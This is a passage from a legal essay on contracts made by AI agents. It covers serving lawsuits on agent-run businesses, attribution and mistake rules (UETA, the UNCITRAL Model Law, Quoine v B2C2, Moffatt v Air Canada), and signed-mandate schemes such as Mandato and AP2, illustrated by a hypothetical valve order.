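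The usual rules for serving an association did not fit Ooki. California lets an association name an agent for service, but Ooki had not. Without an agent, a court can order delivery to a member together with a letter to the association's last known address, but Ooki had no address. Judge Orrick therefore used a fallback provision that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". He found the reasoning in *Rio* persuasive because Ooki, like the gambling company, had chosen the channels the public could use to reach it. He also listed decisions that had allowed service by Facebook and LinkedIn.

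He gave two reasons why the postings were likely to work. The DAO controlled its website and would probably notice a provocative message there. Token holders also took informal votes that grew out of forum discussions, so at least some of them read the forum. Members did notice the postings, which set off a discussion on the forum and on Ooki's Twitter account, and they held an informal vote on how to respond to the lawsuit. The case was also in the national news.

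Ooki DAO still never appeared, which contributed to the default judgment against it, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth (*CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*). In June 2023, the US District Court for the Northern District of California entered that judgment for $643,542 (*Judgment*). The court also imposed permanent trading and registration bans, ordered the website shut down, and held that a DAO is a "person" under commodities trading law (CFTC, 2023).

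The case ended by default, as the outside groups had predicted, but the members had discussed the lawsuit and voted on it, so their absence looks like a choice rather than a failure of notice. The judgment is still a weaker precedent than the CFTC's announcement suggests, because no defendant contested the facts or the law. The finding on notice also rests partly on the members' public debate about the lawsuit, and few other cases will have such evidence.

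### A defendant reachable only through an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent trading as Cedar takes €40,000 from Birch for steel that never arrives. Cedar's profile names no owner, and the only contact is a messaging address that the agent itself answers. Birch wants to sue whoever is behind Cedar and asks an American court for permission to send the legal papers to the agent.

The argument from *Rio* and *Ooki* is that the owner chose this channel and offered no other. But there is no comparable evidence that anyone reads it. Judge Orrick could point to people who read the forum and voted on what they found there, whereas Cedar may run for months without its owner looking at a message. Cedar might file the summons with the advertising or summarise it as a delivery complaint. Even if it replied that it had received the documents, that would prove very little about whether its owner had seen them.

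Birch should therefore look for signs that messages to Cedar reach a person. If Birch had complained earlier and somebody then changed the bank details or replied in a different style, the court could infer that a person was reading the messages. Birch should also try to find the owner through the payment service, the marketplace and the company that hosts the agent. These firms may know the owner's name, and a court can order them to disclose it. If Birch gets a better address this way, *Mullane* requires Birch to use it.

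If the search fails, a court could probably still allow service through Cedar, because *Mullane* accepts even an unpromising method for people whom nobody can find. *Mullane* also notes that owners usually arrange to hear of any direct attack on their property, so seizing the property can help to warn them. An order freezing the account where Cedar collects its money would probably get the owner's attention faster than any message to the agent. Birch could use both methods and put the case number and the court's address in the notice of the freeze.

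None of this would help Birch against Alder, and Birch would not need it, because Alder is an ordinary company that Birch can serve in the ordinary way. American rules allow service on a company's "managing or general agent", but Alder's purchasing software does not become one just because engineers call it an "agent". If Birch sent the papers only to that software, Alder could dispute that it had been served, a dispute Birch could easily have avoided.

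### An address for service on every agent

American states generally require each corporation and limited liability company to name a registered agent, so that there is somebody to serve. The registered agent is a person or firm with a street address in the state that accepts court papers and forwards them to the company. Service is normally complete when the registered agent receives the papers, even if the company never sees them. If a company has no registered agent, state law often allows service on a public official instead. The system can handle large numbers of companies. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that a single building in Wilmington, Delaware, was the address of 285,000 businesses.

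Lawmakers could extend the idea by requiring every AI agent that makes contracts to carry an address for service. Cedar's profile would then name, in machine-readable form, a person or firm authorised to accept court papers for its owner. The owner's name could stay private until a court asked for it. Internet law has two partial precedents. American copyright law protects websites from some claims over their users' uploads only if they register an agent to receive complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools.

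The first concern is cost, which depends mostly on the design. Commercial registered agents in the United States often charge between about $50 and a few hundred dollars a year. If Alder ran 40 purchasing agents, at $100 per appointment it might pay $4,000 a year for separate appointments, or $100 for one that all 40 shared. AI agents that exist for only a few minutes could inherit the address of the agent that created them. A basic register can also be cheap to use. The US Copyright Office set the fee for its directory at $6 when it moved the directory online in 2016.

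Private users need different treatment. Someone whose assistant books restaurants should not have to give each one a home address. The company that supplies the assistant could provide its own address for service and forward any papers to the user. It would need reliable contact details for its customers, which many suppliers already hold for billing.

An official address can also make missed notices more dangerous. Today, Alder could object that a summons sent to its purchasing agent went to the wrong place. Once the law treats delivery to an official address as sufficient, Alder could lose by default because its registered agent had an outdated e-mail address for it. Courts can set default judgments aside, but Alder would have to ask promptly and give a good reason. A sensible rule would require a second notice, sent to the company's registered office if it has one, before a court enters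 a default judgment in a case about an AI agent. This would delay the plaintiff a little and catch many clerical failures.

An impostor could put Alder's address on its own agent, so that Alder received lawsuits over orders it never placed. Recipients can prevent this by accepting an address only in a statement that the company has sealed. Alder's qualified seal already provides part of this protection, because Birch can use the details in its certificate to look up Alder's registered office. Criminals could also send false court papers to real agents and demand immediate payment of a "settlement". An agent should therefore never act on legal papers. It should pass them to a person and send a fixed reply that gives the proper address for service.

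The people behind Cedar would presumably leave the address out or invent one. An unenforced duty would not stop them, just as California's optional filing did not make Ooki DAO name anybody. Marketplaces and payment companies would have to check the address before letting an agent trade, which connects the duty to the wider question of identity registers. The law could also let a court respond to a missing or false address by allowing service through the agent's own inbox, without requiring a long search for its owner. An owner who wanted better notice could get it by registering.

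## Attribution rules: when an agent's act binds a person

Birch cannot collect €40,000 merely by proving that the order for 10,000 valves carries Alder's seal and arrived unaltered at 10:00:00. A contract requires an offer by one party and an acceptance by the other, and an authentic message may not be an offer that binds its sender. It could be a price enquiry, a test accidentally run on the live system, or an order from an employee with no power to place it. A delivery receipt is even weaker evidence of a contract, since companies receive many offers that they never accept.

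Birch therefore needs a rule that treats the order as Alder's act, and must then overcome any defence Alder has, such as mistake. Lawmakers have mostly addressed attribution and defences separately. The attribution rules are short and favour Birch, so a real dispute would mainly be about the defences.

### The American statutes

Section 2(6) of UETA, the American model law, defines an "electronic agent" much as the federal E-SIGN Act does, as an automated means of starting an action or responding to records without an individual's review. Alder's purchasing agent and Birch's sales agent both fit this definition. In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws describes such programs as tools and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. UETA does not apply the law of agency to these programs, despite the term "electronic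 agent". The comments date from 1999, but the Conference already considered AI programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and it left courts to interpret the definition with those abilities in mind.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract by themselves. The Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, applies this rule "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. Alder therefore cannot avoid the contract merely because none of its employees saw the order. But under the same section, as enacted in Maine, the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

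Under section 9, a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which according to the comments includes acts of the person's electronic agent. If Birch shows that Alder was running the purchasing agent, the order was Alder's act. However, under section 9 the effect of the order depends on the context, any agreement between the companies, and other law. Alder can no longer argue that the software, not Alder, placed the order, but it can still argue that the order was a mistake.

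Under Section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, return or destroy anything received as the other side instructs, and not have benefited from what they received. This does not help Alder, because its software made the error, not an individual. Section 10 leaves such cases to the general law of mistake.

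The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lets a party cancel a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake has a material effect on the deal and the party does not bear the risk of it. Enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Alder's staff assumed that the agent would order 1,000 valves, and the error added €36,000 to the bill. But a court might well decide that Alder bore the risk, because it let software that could exceed the limit send orders without a separate check. If the court decided otherwise, the outcome would probably depend on whether Birch had reason to know of the mistake.

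State law normally also determines whether an order meets the E-SIGN Act's condition that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under this condition, if a thief ran a copy of Alder's software with a stolen key, for instance, E-SIGN would not make the thief's order binding on Alder.

*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, calls the legal basis for electronic transactions well established, even though AI agents are new. That is fair about contract formation, but UETA mostly refers courts to law that judges developed for people when software makes a mistake.

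### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts laws that countries can adopt. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2024) adopted in July 2024, covers any computer system that can act without necessary human review, including one whose output is not fully predictable. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce were inadequate for autonomous AI. The new law has ten articles, and the following matter most to Alder and Birch:

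| Article | Rule | Effect on the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it | Alder cannot escape merely because no employee saw the order |
| 7(1) | A procedure that the parties have agreed on determines whose action it was | Relevant if the companies have a framework agreement or trade on a marketplace with such a rule |
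| 7(2) | Without such a procedure, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose | The order is Alder's and the acceptance is Birch's |
| 7(3) | An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution | The order is still Alder's, despite the extra 9,000 valves |
| 8 (optional) | A party may not rely on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the relying party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected | Alder may escape if Birch should have noticed the error |
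| 10 | Using an automated system does not by itself excuse breaking a rule of law | If the contract stands, Alder cannot blame its payment software for failing to pay |

UNCITRAL has used "attribution" in two senses. Its 1996 law on electronic commerce dealt with whether a message came from the person named as the sender. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the new law that Article 7 identifies the person behind an automated system, on the principle that the system is a tool with no will of its own. A seal is good evidence that a message came from the named sender, but it does not establish who uses the software.

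A court would identify the user under Article 7(2) by looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. All of these point to Alder. It does not matter that Alder did not know about the particular order.

Article 8 softens the general principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output. Alder would have to satisfy both conditions, and the one about its own expectations is harder to meet than it may seem. UNCITRAL describes unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems, so Birch could argue that any company using one should expect an occasional wildly wrong order. If courts accepted this, Article 8 would seldom protect the users of AI, for whom UNCITRAL mainly wrote it. The better, narrower reading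 follows the guide, under which the test is whether Alder could reasonably have expected this particular action in the circumstances. Alder arguably could not have expected a tenfold order against a clear instruction, but its case would be much weaker if its agent had made the same mistake the week before.

If Alder satisfies both conditions, Birch cannot enforce the order for 10,000 valves. Article 8 does not reduce the order to 1,000, so other law would determine whether any smaller contract remains. Alder might have to order again, possibly at a higher price.

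No country appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September has no column for it, and UNCITRAL's (2026) report on its work in 2025 lists enactments of three older model laws but not of this one. In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*. Section 14B protects contracts between automated systems in much the same way as Article 5, but the act has no equivalent of Articles 7 or 8. The government has yet to proclaim the date on which the act takes effect.

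More enactments may follow through the Commonwealth, which adopted a model law on digital trade in September 2025. That law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, Alder and Birch would have to write similar rules into a contract to get the benefit of Articles 7 and 8.

### Quoine v. B2C2: what did the programmer know?

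The best-known judgment on a mistake between two trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had somebody to trade with. B2C2 was another market-maker there.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then lost access to outside prices. The list of available orders on Quoine's exchange became abnormally thin. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from that list. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had programmed the software to sell Ether, a cryptocurrency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each if the list was empty. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

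Two other users had borrowed Ether from Quoine. On 19 April, the exchange's software flagged them as at risk of not repaying it and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void or voidable because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known about it. No one at either company saw the trades as they happened, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that the buyers honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such trades. It then looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended.

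The appeal court kept this focus on the programmer. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, it asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The appeal court also considered what he knew up to the time the contract was formed, so the test may also apply to a programmer who discovers the problem later but leaves the software running.

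Quoine lost on this point. Boonen had set the price so that his software could keep running in an empty market, and the court found no mistake that would undo the contracts. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have seen a price 250 times the market rate as an obvious error.

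### When Birch's reader is also a machine

Under the majority's test, Alder would probably lose. Suppose an engineer at Birch told the sales agent to accept any list-price order that Birch could fill from stock. She had no reason to think that only a mistaken buyer would order 10,000 valves at €4, because some customers need that many. The result would be different if she had told the agent to look for orders ten times a customer's usual size and accept them before the customer noticed the mistake.

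However, the test fits Birch's agent badly. The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. Birch's agent produced its response to Alder's order from the engineer's general instructions, an AI model that another company had trained, and the text of the order. The engineer did not choose that response. If only the engineer's knowledge counts, Birch can benefit from an error that any clerk would have spotted, as long as the engineer never thought about that kind of error.

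UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it into operation. UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges.

Article 8 largely avoids the problem because Birch loses if it *should* have known that the order was unexpected, whatever it actually knew. The court must imagine a reasonable person in Birch's situation, so the information available to Birch's system becomes decisive:

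| What Birch's system had | Could Birch reasonably be expected to know? |
|---|---|
| A first order from Alder, at the list price | Probably not, because nothing suggests an error |
| Twenty earlier orders from Alder, each for about 1,000 valves | Arguable: a tenfold increase is a warning, but customers do sometimes expand |
| A €5,000 limit sent in the same message | Yes, because the order contradicts it |
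| A log in which the sales agent noted "likely quantity error" and then accepted | Yes, and it may even amount to actual knowledge |
| An offer to pay €1,000 per valve, or 250 times the list price | Yes, because the price alone shows that something is wrong |

The hardest case is the one with twenty earlier orders. A busy clerk might not remember them, and a court might forgive the clerk for that. Software can compare a new order with every previous one in a fraction of a second, so it is reasonable to expect more of Birch here than of a company that reads its orders by hand. Birch could set its system to hold any order more than five times a customer's previous maximum until the customer confirms it. This rule would have stopped the order for 10,000 valves and delayed few ordinary ones.

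Under this approach, every past order and every line of a long message could later count against Birch, which may tempt it to store less and give its agent less to read. Article 8 limits the advantage of doing so, because a seller that ignores information it would be normal to check may still count as someone who should have known. But courts will need to decide what is normal, with little practice to guide them so far. Alder can improve its position by sending the limit with the order, ideally in a signed mandate that Birch's software can check.

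### Writing the answer into a contract

Companies can set these rules by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, is preparing model terms with UNCITRAL for contracts between businesses. The 28 May 2026 version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is an unapproved working draft and not an official ELI position. Two companies could put the terms in a framework agreement, or a marketplace could impose them on all its users.

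The draft's attribution term begins like the Model Law: whoever uses the system bears the legal effects of its actions. It then offers four options for unexpected outcomes. Suppose that Alder and Birch had defined an unexpected outcome as one that deviates from the settings a user has made in accordance with the contract, and that Alder had set the €5,000 limit properly. The options would then work as follows:

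| Option | Rule | Result for the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user does not bear the effects of an unexpected outcome | The order does not bind Alder |
| B | The user can object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and both parties then review it | Alder escapes if Birch agrees |
| C | As in A, but the user must promptly reject the action, or may promptly accept it | Alder can choose whether to keep the order |
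| D | As in A, but the user must promptly reject the action or lose the exemption | Alder escapes if it complains in time |

Options A, C and D go much further than Article 8 because they would let Alder cancel even if Birch had no way of finding out about the limit. Birch would then bear the loss from an error inside Alder's system and would have to trust Alder's account of its own settings.

Option C also lets Alder see how the price of valves moves before deciding whether to accept the mistake, limited only by the requirement of promptness. If the price rose to €5 shortly after the order, Alder could accept the mistake and gain €10,000. If the price fell to €3, it could reject the mistake and save the same amount. Option C also has no rule for what happens if Alder sends no notice, whereas option D keeps Alder bound in that case.

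Under another definition in the draft, which would be fairer to Birch, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters in the contract itself. The companies could write "no single order above €5,000" into their framework agreement and combine this definition with option D. Birch's software could apply this limit and reject the €40,000 order at once. If Birch accepted it anyway, Alder could get out of the order by complaining promptly.

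The draft also lets companies specify which automated systems they may use. Under one option, a company that uses any other system still bears the legal effects of that system's actions and must compensate the other side for losses. The parties can also agree that the company loses the exemption for unexpected outcomes. This would discourage Alder from switching to a cheap, unreliable agent and leaving Birch to deal with the errors. These terms bind only the parties, so they would not help with a supplier Alder had never dealt with.

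### Tool or agent?

In agency law, a representative with actual authority binds the principal because the principal has consented. A representative who exceeds their instructions can still bind the principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's own conduct has led the other side to reasonably believe that the principal consented. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping the goods.

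If Alder's agent were a human buyer, she would have actual authority for orders up to €5,000. For larger orders, Birch would have to rely on apparent authority. It could argue that Alder gave her a position in which buyers normally place orders, and a secret limit does not usually protect a company from outsiders. But if Alder had only ever paid for orders of about €4,000, Birch would find it harder to argue that those payments showed authority for an order of €40,000.

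The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* rejects a literal application of these rules to software because it treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which means they cannot be agents in the legal sense. Some of the reasons are practical. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the other party, but software has no money. She may also fear dismissal, and she can usually tell that the difference between €5,000 and €40,000 matters to her employer.

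The analogy is still useful because it changes who has to prove what. If software is merely a tool, its user is responsible for everything it does unless a defence applies, and Alder would normally have to prove the facts behind its defence. Under apparent authority, Birch would have to show that Alder's conduct justified Birch's belief that the agent had authority. This difference could decide the case if the evidence is thin.

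The analogy also supports treating what Birch's software has processed as known to Birch, as discussed earlier for Alder's cancellation. The sales agent's note about a "likely quantity error" would then count against Birch.

The analogy works less well when the other side asks the agent about its powers. Apparent authority must come from the principal's conduct, so an agent cannot create it just by claiming to have it. If Birch's agent asked "Are you authorised to spend €40,000?" and Alder's agent replied "Yes", the reply might satisfy a human observer, but that reply alone would not create apparent authority. This is a good rule for AI agents, which can be confidently wrong about their own instructions.

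The Model Law leaves agency law in place for people and companies. If Alder hired a purchasing firm that used its own AI agent, Article 7 might attribute the order to that firm, and agency law would then determine whether the firm had bound Alder.

### Blaming the software

Courts and legislators have been unreceptive to the argument that an AI system is responsible for its own acts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline did not in fact give the discount after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

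Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt, the customer, did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

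*Moffatt* is often cited, but its authority is limited. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation, not whether a chatbot can make a contract. The chatbot's answer was also plausible. A customer promised free flights for life could hardly have claimed to rely on that promise reasonably. The case therefore helps Birch against an argument that the purchasing agent acted on its own, but not against an argument that the error was obvious.

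California has written a similar principle into its civil code. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law mainly affects claims for damages and does not determine whether two companies have a contract. It could matter more if Alder sued the developer of its purchasing agent, because the developer could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence either.

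### Who should bear the loss?

The case for attributing an agent's acts to its user rests mainly on information and control. Birch cannot inspect Alder's agent or know what Alder's staff told it to do. Alder chose the software, gave it the task, and saves money by using it. Alder could also have used ordinary code to block every order above €5,000. If Alder could cancel whenever its agent made a mistake, Birch could not safely ship anything until a human at Alder had confirmed the order, and much of the benefit of automation would be lost. Attribution to the user is also a simple rule, so both companies can know their legal position without first investigating how an AI model works.

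Critics object that the user may be paying for somebody else's mistake, such as an update by the developer that caused the agent to add a zero. The Model Law leaves intact any claim Alder has against its supplier but does not create one. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. If Alder pays €300 a month, the cap would be €3,600, a tenth of the extra cost of the order. Alder might reduce its loss by reselling the valves, but a few such incidents could put a small company in serious trouble.

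This is a good argument for stronger claims against developers, but a weak one for letting Alder cancel. Birch had even less influence on the developer than Alder did, and had no contract with it. Alder can at least compare suppliers, negotiate the cap or buy insurance. The user should therefore usually be bound to the other party and then recover its losses from the developer, provided the law makes recovery realistic.

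Consumers have a better claim to special treatment because they can rarely negotiate with a developer or test its software. The existing rules can also leave them worse off for using an AI agent. UETA's right to cancel covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with somebody else's system, and Mauritius has adopted a similar right for a natural person's "input error". A man who orders ten jackets on a shop's website because he typed 10 instead of 1 may be able to cancel. If he correctly asks his AI assistant for one jacket and it orders ten, he has made no such error, so these rules do not clearly protect him.

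In the EU, consumers can generally withdraw from online purchases within 14 days for any reason. That would allow the buyer to return the jackets, but the right has exceptions, such as goods made to order and hotel bookings for specific dates. The ELI addressed consumers in its 2025 *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. According to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, these are much broader than the Model Law and cover both the contract for supplying an assistant and the effects of using one to make contracts. Covering both makes sense because a consumer whose assistant binds him to a bad deal needs a practical claim against the assistant's supplier.

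The hardest objection concerns chains of agents. Suppose Alder subscribes to a purchasing service from a company called Dover. Dover's agent sends a request for valves to a negotiating agent from a third company, Elm, and Elm's agent places the order with Birch. Alder wanted the valves and benefits from them, Dover deployed the service, and Elm controlled the settings of the agent that sent the message. Each could count as the person who "uses" the system, and UNCITRAL does not say how to weigh its factors.

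Alder is still the natural candidate if the order names it as the buyer and it asked Dover to purchase on its behalf. The answer is less clear if Elm's agent combined Alder's request with those of nine other customers and ordered 10,000 valves in its own name. Elm might then be the buyer, with Alder responsible for only 1,000 valves under a separate agreement. Some writers would even let an AI-run company be the buyer, but Birch would still need to know who stood behind it and whether it could pay. Under Article 7(1), the companies could avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that each order must name one company as the buyer and will count as that company's act. For this to work, Dover and Elm need authority to name Alder, and Birch needs a way to check that authority before accepting.

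## Signed mandates: proving what an agent was allowed to do

So far, Alder's €5,000 limit has existed only in Alder's systems, where Birch could not see it and the purchasing agent could ignore it. A mandate records the limit in a separate file that Alder signs before the agent acts. Software can then compare every order with that file, and a court can later see what Alder had allowed.

### What goes into a mandate

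An August paper, *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), describes one of the more detailed models, in which a program called a proxy sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses. When the agent tries to use a tool, such as the one that sends orders to suppliers, the proxy checks the request against a signed mandate before the tool can run. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot go around it. Racioppi is still building the system, and the paper reports a design and a test plan but no results.

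A mandate has eight fields. Alder's might look like this:

| Field | What it contains | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique reference | ALDER-0417 |
| Principal | Whoever grants the authority, tied to a verifiable identity | Alder, identified by the certificate for its seal |
| Agent | The software's public key, a fingerprint of its installation, and the AI model and version | The purchasing agent's details |
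| Scope | The tools the agent may use, the limits on each, and whether a person must confirm | The order tool, for valves from Birch or two other suppliers, up to €5,000 per order and €20,000 in total, without confirmation |
| Conditions | Circumstances such as the time of day, and a declared purpose | Weekdays from 8:00 to 18:00, to restock valves |
| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 to 31 March |
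| Delegation | Whether the agent may pass its authority on, and how far | One level |
| Signature | The principal's signature over all the other fields | Alder's seal |

The agent field includes the model version because a company may trust one version but not the next. If the developer replaces the model and the proxy detects the change, the old mandate no longer matches the agent, and Alder must decide whether to sign a new one.

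Each limit in the scope field can require that a value equals a given figure, appears on a list, falls within a range, starts with certain characters, or is present. Racioppi rules out anything more complicated so that a person can explain each check in one line. But each check looks at a single value, so the proxy cannot multiply the quantity by the price and has to rely on the order's "total" field. If the agent ordered 10,000 valves but entered a total of €4,000, the order would pass. Alder should therefore have the order tool calculate the total, or add limits of 1,250 valves and €4 per valve, which together keep any order within €5,000.

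### Permit, escalate or deny

The proxy can permit a request, escalate it to a person for confirmation, or deny it. For the order that Alder wanted, 1,000 valves for €4,000, it would run these checks:

1. Alder's signature on the mandate is valid, and Alder has not revoked it.
2. The date and the time of day are within the permitted periods.
3. The mandate covers the order tool.
4. The product and the supplier are on the lists, and €4,000 is below €5,000.
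5. Enough of the €20,000 total is left.

The result is "permit", and the order goes to Birch. The actual order passes the first three checks and fails the fourth, because €40,000 is more than €5,000. The result is "deny", so Birch never receives the order and the companies have no contract to dispute. No AI model takes part in the decision, so the agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. The proxy also denies any request with an expired mandate, an unknown tool or a signature that does not verify.

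If Alder sometimes needs larger orders, it could add a second grant to the scope field that covers orders between €5,000 and €50,000 and requires a person to confirm them. The proxy would then hold the €40,000 order and show it to the purchasing manager next to the clause that requires confirmation. A grant can also forbid an action, but under the paper's decision rule, an action is allowed if any grant permits it, even if another forbids it. Alder is therefore safer listing the suppliers it accepts than the ones it wants to exclude.

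The overall limit matters as much as the limit per order. An agent that mistakenly tries to buy 10,000 valves could place ten orders of €4,000, each acceptable by itself. The overall limit of €20,000 would block the sixth order.

Mandato also lets a principal approve a denied action afterwards, which Racioppi calls ratification. Unlike ratification in agency law, this approval does not make a deal binding, because the proxy blocked the order and Alder would still have to send it.

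### Passing authority down a chain

AI agents often give parts of a task to other agents. Under Mandato, an agent with permission to delegate can issue a sub-mandate, but only a narrower one. The sub-mandate cannot add tools, raise limits, drop conditions, last longer or remove a requirement for human confirmation. Alder's purchasing agent could give a sub-agent a limit of €2,000 per order, but not €8,000. The proxy checks every signature and every narrowing step back to Alder, because the last mandate alone does not prove that the agent that issued it had any authority to pass on.

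This works well for limits per order and less well for totals. The purchasing agent could issue ten sub-mandates, each with a total limit of €20,000. None would exceed the purchasing agent's own mandate, but together they would allow €200,000 in spending. The obvious solution is to count all spending against Alder's original €20,000, which requires a counter that covers every sub-agent. Racioppi lists the interaction between totals and delegation as an open design question.

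Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are harder still. If Alder buys through Dover and Dover uses Elm's agent, each company might run its own proxy with its own counters and revocation data. Mandato does not yet cover this case. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also uses signed mandates, but its current version does not cover delegation between agents. Until somebody solves these problems, Alder would be wise to forbid delegation to other companies' agents.

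### Letting the seller and the payment firms check

Alder runs Mandato's proxy, and Birch may never see the mandate. If the proxy fails or Alder never installs one, Birch cannot tell that an order is too large. Several payment protocols therefore give outsiders something to check.

Google published AP2 in 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the authority into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to payment firms. If nobody at Alder would be present for the purchase, it would work like this:

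1. Alder's purchasing manager approves two "open" mandates on a screen that no AI model controls. The checkout mandate allows 1,000 valves from Birch. The payment mandate allows up to €5,000. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The agent assembles the order, and Birch signs a checkout for 1,000 valves at €4,000.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates. Each contains the hash of Birch's signed checkout, which ties it to that purchase.
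4. The provider of Alder's payment credentials, for instance a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
5. Birch checks the checkout mandate and completes the sale.
6. Birch and its payment processor return signed receipts, each with the hash of the mandate it answers.

If the agent had tried to buy 10,000 valves, Birch's software should have rejected the order, because the quantity in a checkout mandate must match exactly. The wallet provider should also have refused the €40,000 payment. AP2 requires a signed receipt for a rejection as well as for a sale. These receipts resemble the non-repudiation protocols described earlier much more than an ordinary "order received" message does, but nothing in the exchange forces Birch to send one.

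Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with the agent's identity. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its request to a seller's website, and the seller verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists what the agent sends: a statement that it is a trusted agent wanting to browse or buy, data on whether the customer already has an account with the seller, and optional payment details. The seller, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. This helps Birch tell a legitimate purchasing agent from a malicious bot. But the list does not include a spending limit, so the order for 10,000 valves could arrive with a valid signature from an approved agent.

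A limit can also be out of date or already used up. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by executives of ChainIT, describes a system the company sells to address this problem. The system keeps a permanent record of what a company granted, but checks separately whether the grant is still valid each time the agent wants to use it. Before a payment, it also reserves the amount against the agent's total limit and issues a credential that works once, for that exact transaction. The payment gateway recalculates the transaction's hash and compares it with the credential before sending the money.

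In the paper's example, a procurement agent may spend $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. When $5,000 is left for the month, two payments of $4,000 arrive at the same moment. The system reserves the money first, so one payment succeeds and the other fails. If it only checked the balance for each payment, both would go through. The agent may also prepare a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but two authorised people must approve it, and their approval does not raise the agent's own limit.

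These examples concern payments, and a check at payment could be too late for Alder. If Birch sells on 30 days' credit, the companies may have a contract at 10:00:02 but no payment until a month later. Blocking the payment would then leave Alder owing €40,000. Alder needs the check before the order leaves its systems, or at the latest before Birch accepts.

| | Who signs what | Who checks | Control on total spending | How authority ends |
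|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandato | The principal signs the mandate | The principal's own proxy | Quotas | Expiry or a signed revocation |
| AP2 | The user, or the agent's provider, signs the open mandates; the agent signs the closed ones | Seller, wallet provider and payment processor | Optional budget, and rules against reuse | Mainly short expiry |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its request | Seller or its web traffic provider, using Visa's registry | None among the data listed above | Presumably removal from the registry |
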